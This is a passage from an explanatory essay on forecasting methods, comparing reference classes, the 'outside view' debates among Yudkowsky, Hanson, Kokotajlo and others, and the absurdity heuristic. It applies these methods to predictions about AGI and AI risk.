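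Yudkowsky's condition has a gap too, because he declined to define "obvious". He worried that a list of criteria would only give people more ways to argue for the class they wanted. But a forecaster can test a class by redrawing it in several reasonable ways and seeing whether the answer changes. In the curriculum case, the expert could not think of any team that had finished in less than seven years, so any narrower selection from the teams he recalled would also have made a two-year estimate look absurd. When the answer barely changes, it doesn't much matter which of these classes the forecaster chose. Hanson's class of unprecedented predictions would probably do badly on this test, since its success rate must depend heavily on whether it includes prophets as well as engineers.

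### The similarity rule

Yudkowsky developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), a LessWrong essay that also accuses people of using the phrase to end arguments. He examines what a forecaster knows when the method works well, using the example of an imaginary student who planned to finish the last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. The student plans to finish the next assignment eight days early. A forecaster who has this record, and many similar records for other assignments, can safely predict that the student will finish one day early and offer the student a bet.

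The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the experiments that favour the outside view, the new case came from the same source as the old ones. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many of its balls.
2. The old cases were informative because similar causes were at work each time, and because the new case differed from them no more than they differed from one another.
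3. An AI that repeatedly improves its own design differs far more than that from farming, the Industrial Revolution or anything else people compare it with.
4. The experiments therefore give no reason to trust such comparisons over other arguments. They are analogies, and people can choose an analogy to suit a conclusion.

*The Outside View's Domain* uses a dialogue by Plato as an example of a misleading analogy. According to the dialogue, life and death are opposites, like waking and sleeping. Waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so the living must come from the dead, and the souls of the dead must exist somewhere in the meantime. The inference about sleeping and waking is sound, and both are familiar, but it is no guide to life and death because falling asleep and dying are different processes.

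The first premise fits the studies Yudkowsky cites, on Christmas shopping and student essays, but it fits others less well. The computer tutorial that Buehler and colleagues assigned looked similar to the students' earlier assignments, yet the students' remembered record would have misled them. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project predicted wars and elections, which differ from one another much more than homework assignments do, and those who said they used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. That evidence is only a correlation, but it means the experiments haven't shown that the outside view fails when cases are less alike. They mostly leave the question open, which is enough for Yudkowsky's fourth step but not for a claim that loose comparisons are worthless.

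The second premise includes a similarity rule, that a new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. One weakness of this rule is that a new case qualifies more easily when the class is more varied. A class that contains ancient prophecies, political utopias and predictions of nuclear war is so mixed that a prediction about AI may fit in as well as anything else. But a thirteenth assignment that is slightly longer than twelve nearly identical ones would not qualify. The rule therefore needs the accompanying condition that similar causes operate in every case, which a forecaster can judge only by thinking about how the cases work.

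### Reference class tennis

The 2010 essay was partly a reply to a LessWrong blogger called taw. Taw had argued that people have always believed a new world, good or evil, was about to arrive, and that they have been wrong every time. Taw put belief in an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far surpasses people, in the same class and said it deserved a very low probability. Taw treated cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, the same way, arguing that everything that had ever promised eternal life had failed. Taw invited readers to find a convincing reference class in which such things were likely, but doubted that they would.

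They found several. One reader suggested things people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines, turning one element into another and travelling to the planets. For cryonics, another suggested methods of reviving people from what was once considered irreversible death, such as resuscitation after the heart has stopped.

Yudkowsky used the term *reference class tennis* for this kind of dispute, in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. He listed taw's class alongside one that Hanson had used to forecast economic growth, then added one of his own to show how easily he could join in.

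| Proposed by | Reference class | Past members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Prophecies and similar beliefs, none fulfilled by taw's count | No intelligence explosion |
| Hanson | Shifts to a much faster rate of growth | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economy as a whole speeds up |
| Yudkowsky | Fundamental changes in how complex designs come about | The origin of life, and the start of human design alongside evolution | A break so large that forecasts of continuity will look absurdly cautious |

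One of these classes will seem right in retrospect, but nobody can know in advance which one. If a single AI project races ahead of the others, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will compare it to the start of farming, and if nothing much happens, they will compare the excitement to the apocalyptic prophecies in the Book of Daniel. Yudkowsky therefore preferred to reason from causes, and accepted that this would support only weak and vague predictions.

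Taw's record of zero successes is open to dispute. Some readers objected that the Industrial Revolution did create a new world. Taw could reply that the class consists of beliefs, and that few people foresaw industrial society. But the success rate would then depend on how many people did foresee it and how closely their predictions had to match. Taw had no list of cases that could settle this. Even a record of zero doesn't justify a probability of zero. If a hundred independent predictions have all failed, the true success rate could still be about 3 percent without the record being surprising. More importantly, the class groups beliefs by what they promise and ignores the evidence behind them, so a prediction based on scripture counts the same as a similar one based on laboratory results, though the two can deserve very different treatment.

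Still, taw's class has some value, because it shows that people often become convinced, on grounds that seem good to them, that they live just before a great transformation. Anyone who believes this about AI has reason to check the belief more carefully than usual.

Taw's and Hanson's reference classes conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different questions. Taw's concerns how often predictions of a new world come true, while Hanson's concerns how much growth speeds up when a shift occurs. Someone could consistently think that an intelligence explosion is unlikely but would speed up growth enormously if it happened. Some of the disagreement disappears once forecasters agree on the exact event they are forecasting.

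### Similarity as a matter of degree

Hanson replied to the 2010 essay in its comments. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there is no sharp line between inside and outside views, and said they differ in the kind of concepts people use. An outside view relies on surface features that are widely known to be useful, such as a growth rate, while an inside view relies on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Hanson thought the important question was how well grounded the concepts are. He suggested that Yudkowsky examine what his own concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had done when they reasoned with them.

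This reply does weaken the similarity rule as a strict boundary. Even someone forecasting when they will finish their Christmas shopping has to decide whether to count every year of their adult life or only the years since they had children. That is also a judgment about similarity, though a much easier one. With the pooling formula, a forecaster can express this difference in degree by counting a distant class as two earlier cases and a close one as fifty, and the comparison doesn't suddenly become worthless at any point in between.

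But if a class carries only as much weight as two cases, nearly any other good evidence will outweigh it. So a person can accept that similarity comes in degrees and still agree with Yudkowsky about AI in practice. The reply also doesn't settle who decides how similar the cases are. Yudkowsky asked how a discussion should continue after one person declares that their reference class is better because their concepts lie closer to the surface. He proposed listing the underlying events without the labels. He thought the history of farming would seem to have little bearing on self-improving AI if it were described this way.

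They immediately ran into the difficulty over a different question, how aliens would treat us if we met them. Hanson thought the obvious outside view came from previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it shouldn't come from the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would imply that very advanced aliens would be very peaceful. He had also pointed out that most stars don't appear to have been consumed, and that one could as easily conclude from this that any nearby aliens are environmentalists. Hanson accepted the observation about the stars as a second, weak piece of outside evidence. Both men had studied the subject for years, but they could not agree on which reference class was obvious, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2005.

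Hanson later gave a more usable standard, which Muehlhauser quotes in the essay discussed below. Hanson argued that new theories and categories are easy to invent, so for distant questions people should rely on ones that have already worked on familiar questions. He preferred categories that "a substantial intellectual community working on related problems" had found useful. This standard would exclude classes invented for the dispute, including Yudkowsky's two changes in how designs come about, and also the class of unprecedented predictions that Hanson had proposed in 2005. His growth class does better, because economists have long experience with growth rates. But that experience is mainly with countries over decades, and it is doubtful how far it supports putting animal brains and factories in one series. A category can also work well on familiar questions because nothing fundamental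 changes there, which may not be true of distant questions.

### Using several classes at once

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser tried to get past disputes over which reference class is right by using several. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, recommended combining multiple reference classes and other simple models, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result using inside knowledge. He also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind them that there are others.

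His everyday example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. The diner can combine evidence from online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own past enjoyment of Asian food. Suppose the diner then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the earlier evidence covers this effect, but it would be silly to ignore it.

A more serious example is the speed of individual computer processors, which had risen for decades through several changes in technology. Extrapolating the trend would have led someone to expect further increases. (Muehlhauser counts this as an outside view, though it involves no reference class.) But anyone who understood how much power faster chips would use, and how hot they would run, had reason to expect trouble in about 2005, and the trend broke down in 2004.

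Readers suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had predicted this. At Muehlhauser's request, a researcher checked the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps. The industry had identified the main physical obstacles well in advance and warned that progress might stall in about 2003 to 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would, and the roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still contained speed targets that proved far too high. Before the event, inside knowledge justified serious doubt about the trend, but not a confident forecast.

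Combining classes deals well with Yudkowsky's complaint, quoted by Muehlhauser, that forecasts from a single favourite class are often more precise than anyone's knowledge could justify. If three plausible classes give 1, 20 and 60 percent, a forecaster who reports all three at least shows how uncertain the matter is.

It deals less well with bias. Equal weights on those three figures give 27 percent. A sceptic who gives the lowest figure a weight of 70 percent, the middle one 20 percent and the highest 10 percent gets 11 percent, and someone who reverses the weights gets 46 percent. A sceptic could also keep the weights equal but split the lowest class into three by counting religious prophecies, political utopias and failed inventions separately. If each has a base rate of 1 percent, the average falls from 27 to about 17 percent without any new evidence.

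Muehlhauser bases his case for combining models on election forecasting, machine learning and Tetlock's earlier research, in which the best political forecasters tended to draw on many perspectives. Election forecasting and machine learning provide many outcomes, so people can learn which models deserve more weight. There are no past arrivals of AI from which to learn the weights. Yudkowsky's question about the homework experiments applies here too, because the evidence that combining works comes mostly from problems with plentiful feedback. Combining models is still sensible, mainly because relying on a single class is worse, but the weights are a matter of judgment.

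### Safeguards against selective choice

The most effective precaution against choosing a class for the answer it gives is to fix the class before looking at its base rate, which rules out the search through eighty groups described earlier. The British additions to railway budgets have this protection, because officials set them in advance for whole types of project. Hanson's preference for established categories gives similar protection, because the people who created those categories weren't trying to win the present argument.

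This gives less protection for AI, because anyone who joins the debate already knows roughly how prophecies and industrial revolutions turned out. People with no stake in the dispute could choose the classes, or they could read descriptions of past cases with the outcomes removed and pick those most like the new one, though they would still recognise the famous cases.

A public list of cases guards against selective memory. Its author should first write down the rule for including a case, then list every case found, with its outcome and source. A critic can then point to an omission, or to a failure that should count as a partial success. Taw's zero percent and Hanson's proposed class of unprecedented predictions both needed such a list. Compiling it would be slow, and much of the dispute would move to borderline cases. But people can usually make more progress on whether a particular prediction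 came true than on whether AI is "like" a religion.

Reporting several reference classes helps readers see how much the answer depends on which one is used. This works best when the author's opponents nominate some of the classes, because one person's choices may all lean the same way. The author should give each base rate separately before combining them, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

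These precautions restrain a forecaster who has many cases to choose from, but they can't add cases when only a few exist. Even the most careful list of Hanson's growth shifts would have only four entries. The forecast would depend mostly on how similar the forecaster judged those shifts to be to what comes next, as with the group of five in the pooling example.

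## The other things people call the outside view

Taw at least compared AI with a set of past cases, failed prophecies, though nobody had listed them. Many forecasts that people call outside views don't use past cases at all. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) argued that people should stop using the phrase because it had come to cover so many different practices.

Two years earlier, Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had summarised the research behind *Superforecasting* and urged readers to use the outside view far more than came naturally. He changed his mind as he noticed what people, himself included, were doing under that name. One person told him that because nobody had ever seen an AGI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI's abilities, any attempt to understand one had to rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the method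 would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

### Seven practices under one name

Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call the outside view. The list has seven entries, not counting one specific model of AI timelines.

| Practice | What the forecaster does | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counts how often similar past events happened | Estimates the chance of AGI from how often other ambitious research fields reached their goals |
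| Trend extrapolation | Continues a measured series | Extends the growth of the world economy to the point where only AGI could explain it |
| Averaging several methods | Weights the results of different methods by intuition | Gives half the weight to a favourite model and half to everything else |
| Correcting for a suspected bias | Moves an estimate away from the direction of the bias | Expects AGI later, because people who expect it soon are more likely to join the field |
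| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of a large group | Takes the median date from a survey of experts |
| Distrust of what sounds strange | Lowers the probability of odd claims | Doubts AI risk because it sounds like science fiction |
| A bare prior | Starts from a probability that no data support | Calls AGI unlikely because it seems like a rare sort of event |

He also listed things people called the inside view, including detailed causal models, specialist knowledge, vividly imagining how events will unfold, and deference to a few trusted people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's timelines model appears on both lists. Extending a trend can also fit either one. Someone who only extends the line is taking the outside view, but someone who also argues that it is the right line to extend is taking the inside view, even though the forecast is the same.

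Kokotajlo compiled the lists from what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, and he guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the phrase involved reference classes. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* gives two more ways people use the terms. Some people use "inside view" for what a person concludes alone and "outside view" for what they conclude after considering that others disagree. Others use the terms for first-person and third-person perspectives, as when a psychiatrist wonders whether to explain a depressed patient's behaviour by the patient's reasons or by brain chemistry.

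People were already using the term broadly in 2007. According to a reader's comment on *The Outside View’s Domain*, Hanson wrote that year that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias let an outside view overrule an inside one. By that definition, nearly any correction to someone's first impression counts as an outside view.

### Borrowed credibility

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that the name makes weak reasoning seem well supported. His argument has four steps:

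1. Experiments and forecasting tournaments support reference class forecasting.
2. People use the name "outside view" for reference class forecasting and for several other practices.
3. Because they share the name, the other practices get some of the trust that reference class forecasting earned.
4. The experiments did not test those other practices, so this trust is undeserved.

He thinks each of the other practices, including distrust of what sounds strange, is appropriate in some situations. But he objects to people defending them with evidence about something else.

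The first step needs qualifying, because the planning experiments mostly reduced optimism rather than error, and the tournament training covered much more than reference classes. The evidence for the method also comes mostly from questions much easier than forecasting AGI, so it supports even an AGI forecast that uses a proper reference class somewhat less than it appears to.

The third step is a claim about how listeners react, and Kokotajlo supports it only with his own experience. A researcher could test it by giving people the same forecast with and without the words "on the outside view" and asking how much they trust it.

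One early case does fit his description. In their 2005 exchange, Hanson defended even crude outside views by pointing to simple linear models, which rate a case on a few factors, add up the ratings, and often predict better than experts do. But in the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky noted that in the psychologist Robyn Dawes's work on medical experts, the factors were the experts' own judgments about parts of the problem, and the researchers made up the weight given to each. The result shows that people combine details inconsistently and that a fixed formula can do it better, but not that a forecaster should set the details aside and look up similar cases.

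Kokotajlo also criticises a method he had sometimes used, in which the forecaster makes several outside-view estimates, adds an inside view only if they feel expert enough to have one, and averages everything using intuitive weights. Tetlock, by contrast, wants every forecaster to adjust the base rate for the case at hand, whether or not they are a specialist.

The recipe works especially badly with the broad meaning of "outside view", because several of the estimates may come from the same source. Suppose a causal model gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by some date. The forecaster adds three outside views of 4 percent each, because the idea sounds strange, because the prior seems low and because most people don't expect it. Averaging the four equally gives 13 percent. But all three low figures may reflect how unfamiliar the idea is. If the forecaster counts them as one estimate, the average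 is 22 percent.

### Evidence for trends, averages, crowds and priors

Some of these practices have good evidence of their own. The best-known evidence for trend extrapolation comes from forecasting competitions. In the first large one, in 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared methods on 1,001 series of business, economic and population data. Simple methods of extending a series often did as well as sophisticated ones. But the longest forecasts covered six years, so the result is little evidence that extending a trend works over several decades, or past the point where AI changes the economy that produced the trend.

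The same competition supports averaging, since combined forecasts were on average more accurate than the methods that went into them. Part of this advantage is mathematically guaranteed. Under scoring rules such as the Brier score, where lower is better, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the separate forecasts do on average. Suppose one method gives an event a 20 percent chance, another gives it 60 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the averaged forecast of 40 percent scores 0.36. An averaged forecast can still do much worse than the best method, and it doesn't correct an error that all the methods share.

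People also defend averaging with Tetlock's finding that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When a reader raised this in the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky replied that hedgehogs have worse incentives, meaning internal ones. Perhaps they care more about defending their big idea than about being right. In that case we can use the finding to decide which experts to trust, but not to judge whether a hedgehog would predict better by averaging a few more models.

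Another reason to defer to the many is that a crowd's average forecast benefits when its members make different mistakes. Market prices beat every language model in *Forecast-Dojo*, but the public clearly lost to the superforecasters in *ForecastBench*, so a forecaster's choice of crowd matters a great deal.

A bare prior has no comparable evidence behind it. Anyone who reasons with probabilities needs a prior, but that doesn't make a particular prior accurate. *Outside View as the Main Debiasing Technique*, a LessWrong post, describes using the outside view to imagine base rates by picturing the issue from further away. An imagined base rate is still a guess, though the exercise may be useful. Kokotajlo asks people to say whether a prior comes from a reference class, a model or intuition. He adds, crediting a reader of his draft, that "on priors" can hide the same confusion as "on the outside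 view".

### Correcting a bias by intuition

Bias correction is one of Kokotajlo's two main examples of borrowed credibility, and it is easy to confuse with what the original research recommended. A supervisor who adds three weeks to a student's estimate because earlier thesis students ran that late doesn't need to know which biases caused the delay. The three weeks are the net result of all the biases, including any that made students too pessimistic.

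Someone who corrects a forecast by intuition doesn't have this information. Suppose a researcher's model of AI progress gives 2040 as the most likely date for AGI. The researcher remembers that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on the subject, and moves the date to 2050 "in accordance with the outside view", without using the record of past forecasts to decide on ten years.

The researcher also considered only one bias. Perhaps they had already chosen cautious figures for the model because they were afraid of looking foolish. If that made the estimate eight years too late and the selection effect made it three years too early, the right correction would be to move it five years earlier. Knowing about one bias isn't enough to tell whether the estimate is too early or too late overall.

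It isn't clear that the bias affected the estimate in this case. The selection effect gives the researcher a reason to be less impressed when colleagues agree. The date probably needs correcting if it came from their opinions, but if it came from a calculation based on public data, the researcher would do better to check whether anyone chose the inputs to suit the answer.

The planning experiments give little reason to trust guessed corrections, since the students' worst-case predictions were still too optimistic and some of Friesdorf's participants overcorrected. A guessed correction may still be better than none if the bias is large and nothing obvious offsets it. In Kokotajlo's example of an acceptable correction, a forecaster doubles an estimate because things usually take longer than people expect, but admits that the doubling is a guess and that they should look for data.

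### When strangeness is evidence

Kokotajlo's other main example is what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, the habit of doubting a claim because it sounds bizarre. LessWrong's wiki entry *Absurdity heuristic* says this habit normally helps people detect nonsense. For example, someone who gets a letter promising a pot of gold in return for their wallet doesn't need to investigate.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes three situations in which the habit misleads people:

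- **They know the underlying laws.** Most objects fall, so a rising one seems absurd. But someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation.
- **They have other abstract evidence.** Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine brings no net benefit. This sounds absurd because medicine cures people. The finding may be wrong, but its absurdity is no reason to ignore the studies.
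- **The familiar pattern doesn't last.** Over fifty years, technology and society change so much that an accurate description of the future would usually sound absurd.

As an example of the first, Yudkowsky tells how the inventor Lee de Forest was accused of fraud in 1913 for telling the public that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic. His accusers called this absurd, but engineers did it two years later.

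For the third, Yudkowsky explains elsewhere why people are so bad at judging what could happen in the future. According to a summary of his *Why Is the Future So Absurd?*, hindsight makes past changes look like obvious steps towards today's normal world, and people struggle to imagine changes larger than those they have already seen. He still thinks some things can be ruled out. As far as anyone knows, he writes, no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists had to count mass as a form of energy to keep the law true. Even with that change, the law has held up far better than most people's sense of what is normal.

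Yudkowsky then claims that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter replied that he was considering only absurd-sounding things that happened and leaving out the absurd predictions that failed. The objection is a good one, because on yes-or-no questions, giving every absurd-sounding claim a 1 percent chance earns a worse Brier score than always saying 50 percent only if more than about a quarter of the claims come true. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that so many do.

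The same commenter later said that people use "absurd" to mean either that a claim sounds implausible on the surface or that its probability is close to zero. The commenter thought surface implausibility was at least weak evidence against a claim, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it can never justify a probability close to zero for a prediction about the distant future.

How much a claim's strangeness should count against it depends on how often true claims of the same kind sound strange. Suppose a person would otherwise give a claim a 20 percent chance of being true. In a field they know well, perhaps 2 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones sound strange to them, so sounding strange should lower the claim's probability to about 1 percent. For technology fifty years from now, perhaps 60 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones sound strange, so the probability should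 fall only to about 16 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why sounding strange can be strong evidence against a miracle cure and only weak evidence against a claim about technology in 2075.

Strangeness is therefore most informative to people who have seen many claims of the same kind and learned which were true. An experienced engineer's sense that a design looks wrong deserves attention. A person who has never studied biology may find it absurd that humans descend from other animals, but this mostly reflects what they are used to. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that a man who refuses to consider evolution any further because it is absurd has clearly done something wrong, and asks how the rest of us can avoid the same mistake. He rejects the easy answer that other people will correct us.

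One partial check is to notice what makes the feeling fade. If an idea stops sounding strange after someone has heard it twenty times, though they have learned nothing new about it, the feeling came from unfamiliarity, and its fading is no evidence for the idea. The remark that AI risk sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult mixes this feeling with a real comparison. Unlike the feeling, the comparison gives researchers something to count, because they can tally the predictions of doomsday cults and argue about whether AI researchers belong in the same group.

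### Whether to keep the phrase

A reader who reviewed Kokotajlo's post on LessWrong praised it but rejected its main recommendation, a permanent ban on the term "outside view". The reviewer wrote that "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism" are still useful concepts even though people misuse them all the time. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views very helpful and thought many items on Kokotajlo's list were valid uses of the term. The reviewer also objected that tabooing a word is supposed to be a temporary exercise, in which people replace the word with what they mean so that they can think more clearly. The reviewer preferred that speakers consider whether a more specific term would be better, and that listeners ask speakers what they mean.

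The comparison with "entropy" doesn't quite work, because a physicist can point to a definition when someone misuses that word, and "the outside view" has no agreed definition. The obvious one is reference class forecasting, but the reviewer thought this was too narrow and did not propose another. This makes it hard to tell a misuse from a legitimate extension. The reviewer did concede that enough misuse can make a term harmful to communication.

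Kokotajlo answered that the moderate version was very sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. He thought the disagreement depended on the taboo's effects in practice. Some people had told him that it helped their conversations, while the reviewer remembered it doing harm. Kokotajlo suggested that polling the community would be the ideal way to find out.

Another commenter agreed that the phrase had made Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry sound stronger than it was, but still found the two lists useful. The commenter thought the practices on the outside list were ways to look for patterns and those on the inside list were ways to look for mechanisms. The commenter used the terms only to keep track of an argument's purpose, without implying that either kind of argument was better or had science behind it.

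This difference is real, and forecasters need words for it, but it doesn't match the lists very well. The lists separate deference to the many from deference to the few, though neither involves a mechanism. A forecaster who averages several methods may be averaging several causal models.

Kokotajlo had expected this kind of objection. He accepted that the items on each list have something in common, but said he could shuffle them into new lists that made at least as much sense. In his reply to the review, he added that there was no good evidence that what the items share makes them more reliable. Someone who uses "outside view" for patterns can accept this, as the second commenter did, but can't control how listeners understand the phrase.

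### Hanson's continuum

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in 2010 that the two views differ by degree, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. This suggests another way to organise these practices. Hanson called these concepts abstractions, because each describes many cases by ignoring most of their details. According to a summary of Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), a forecast based on an abstraction succeeds if the abstraction keeps the details that matter. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson said his own abstractions came from research on economic growth.

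The difference between the outside and inside views might be one of degree. *The Outside View isn't magic*, another LessWrong post, points out that choosing a reference class for a project is much like running a regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome from several measured features. A planner might first predict a project's length from its budget, then add the team's size, incentives and own estimate. Each addition brings in more detail about the case, but there is no clear point at which the method changes from an outside view to an inside one.

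However, the continuum combines two separate questions, whether a forecast relies on surface features or on the inner workings of the case, and how well its concepts have worked before. Hanson tends to treat surface features as the safer choice, but Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* contains a clear counterexample. The character Plato admits that people trust engineers' detailed calculations because such calculations have often succeeded. These calculations depend on inner workings and have an excellent record. The strangeness heuristic depends entirely on surface features, and nobody has shown that it works well for the distant future.

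If the track record is what matters, a listener needs to know which practice produced a forecast and how that practice has done on similar questions. "On the outside view, AGI is unlikely by 2040" tells the listener neither. Kokotajlo's suggested replacements are more informative. If a forecaster says "I'm deferring to the markets", the listener can ask how well markets predict events that far away, and if the forecaster says "that was just a wild guess", the listener knows there is no record to ask about.

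## When it is reasonable to set an argument aside

Someone may find no mistake in a detailed argument that advanced AI will escape human control, yet not believe it or change their estimate, because they remember that many careful arguments about the future turned out wrong. Yudkowsky complains that the outside view gives people an excuse for this, because they never have to say which step of the argument fails. Whether this person is sensible or evasive depends mostly on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones, and on what they do after setting one aside.

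### Convincing arguments for false conclusions

Scott Alexander makes the best case for the listener who sets an argument aside in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first published in 2013). When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. This went on for several more rounds.

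Alexander got out of this by reading other unorthodox authors. One theory traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to giant waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed practically proven to him, but they couldn't all be true. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology believed. He uses the term *epistemic learned helplessness* for this attitude, in which a person knows that they judge arguments in some field badly and so stops trying to judge them.

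He defends it with Bayes' rule. A convincing argument is evidence for a claim only if such arguments are more common for true claims than for false ones. The table uses invented figures to show how a convincing argument affects the probability of a claim that starts at 5 percent.

| Listener | How often arguments for true claims convince them | How often arguments for false claims convince them | Probability after a convincing argument |
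|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell them apart | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Slightly better than that | 80% | 60% | 7% |
| Specialist | 80% | 10% | 30% |

Alexander is in the same position as the first listener when the subject is ancient history, and he is right to ignore the argument. But he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, which doesn't follow. The calculation leaves the 5 percent unchanged and gives him no reason to lower it to zero.

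Anyone unsure about AI can also use his solution as a test, by reading the best case that AI is dangerous and the best case that it isn't. If both seem decisive, the reader's own sense of being convinced is a poor guide on this subject.

Deciding what to believe instead is harder. Alexander could fall back on the archaeologists, but experts on AI disagree widely, so a person who ignores all the arguments keeps whatever they happened to believe before. Alexander concedes that the habit of setting arguments aside also protects false beliefs, since in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people never acquire the habit, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

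### Who stays to hear the whole argument

People who worry about AI sometimes say that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that most people who do engage end up agreeing. An essay quoted in the LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* explains how this could happen with almost any claim, true or false. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who aren't persuaded leave. The rest stay, raise their remaining objections and hear a second round.

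Suppose the case for a claim has four steps, each of which would persuade 70 percent of any audience, and people leave when a step fails to persuade them. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, 700 stay for the second, 490 for the third and 343 for the fourth, which persuades 240. Believers can truthfully say that 70 percent of the people who heard the whole argument accept it. But if all 1,000 had heard the whole argument, only 24 percent would have accepted every step. Believers can also say that any sceptic rejected a step that most people who heard it accepted.

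This happens whether or not the claim is true, so it is not evidence that AI is safe, but it does make agreement among people who have studied the question weaker evidence of danger. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on the EA Forum, raises this worry about effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The commenter thinks the effect is especially dangerous there because so many arguments about AI risk are qualitative. The LessWrong post adds that a few exceptionally able people sometimes see what nearly everyone else misses. Outsiders find it hard to tell such a group from one whose sceptics have left.

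In a comment on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Raemon objected that this way of thinking only helps people decide whom to defer to. He had once held back on AI risk because the arguments were complicated and he could imagine clever people talking him into it. His objection is fair for people who can judge an argument's steps. To help everyone else, a researcher could choose people at random, pay them to hear every round of the arguments, and count how many agree at the end.

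The arguments a reader encounters are also a selected sample. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to write about the danger than people who think it isn't, many of whom work on something else. AI companies have a financial interest in the opposite conclusion. If a reader has seen twelve arguments on one side and three on the other, the difference mainly reflects who had reason to write. Some arguments may never be published, because a detailed explanation of how easy it would be to build a dangerous AI would help someone build one.

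### Limits on the weight of one argument

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks it can be right to limit an argument's influence even after examining it and finding no flaw. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he contrasts two ways of making decisions. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is. A perspective's robustness is roughly how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought.

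Karnofsky's example compares two charities. Charity A vaccinates children, and Charity B funds research that might help people settle in space one day. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then discounts for uncertainty. They cut A's estimate by 50 percent twice, which leaves a quarter of it. B is more speculative, so they cut its estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, which leaves one part in 8,000. B still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which it easily could be, because it depends on a guess about how many people might live in space.

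A cluster thinker counts B's enormous figure as one point in B's favour and largely ignores how big the figure is. They give an argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times better.

One reason for the limit is that a single bad estimate can ruin a long argument. Karnofsky mentions Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which rests on ten propositions that Hanson thought were each 50 to 80 percent likely. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an equally unlikely condition, the result is far too optimistic. Another reason is that people correct their calculations with the same judgment that produced them. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. That person would do better to rule out unusual and extreme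 actions for the evening than to discount the benefits of jumping by 90 percent.

The limit can lead to the wrong choice, since sometimes one option really is 100,000 times better. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some effective altruists' views on which global catastrophes are most worrying. He had thought they were naive chains of logic, but later found that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had assumed.

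He also claims only that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, though people sometimes take him to mean that it leads to more accurate beliefs. Someone can decide on these grounds not to fund AI safety work without a view on how likely a catastrophe is, but then they can't cite that decision as evidence that the risk is low.

### Disagreement between equals

People sometimes have to set aside their own argument. Suppose Ana and Ben are splitting a $180 restaurant bill, plus a 20 percent tip, among five people. Both work out each person's share in their heads, and each gets such sums right 95 percent of the time. Ana gets $43.20 and Ben gets $45. Philosophers call Ana and Ben *epistemic peers* because they are equally likely to be right.

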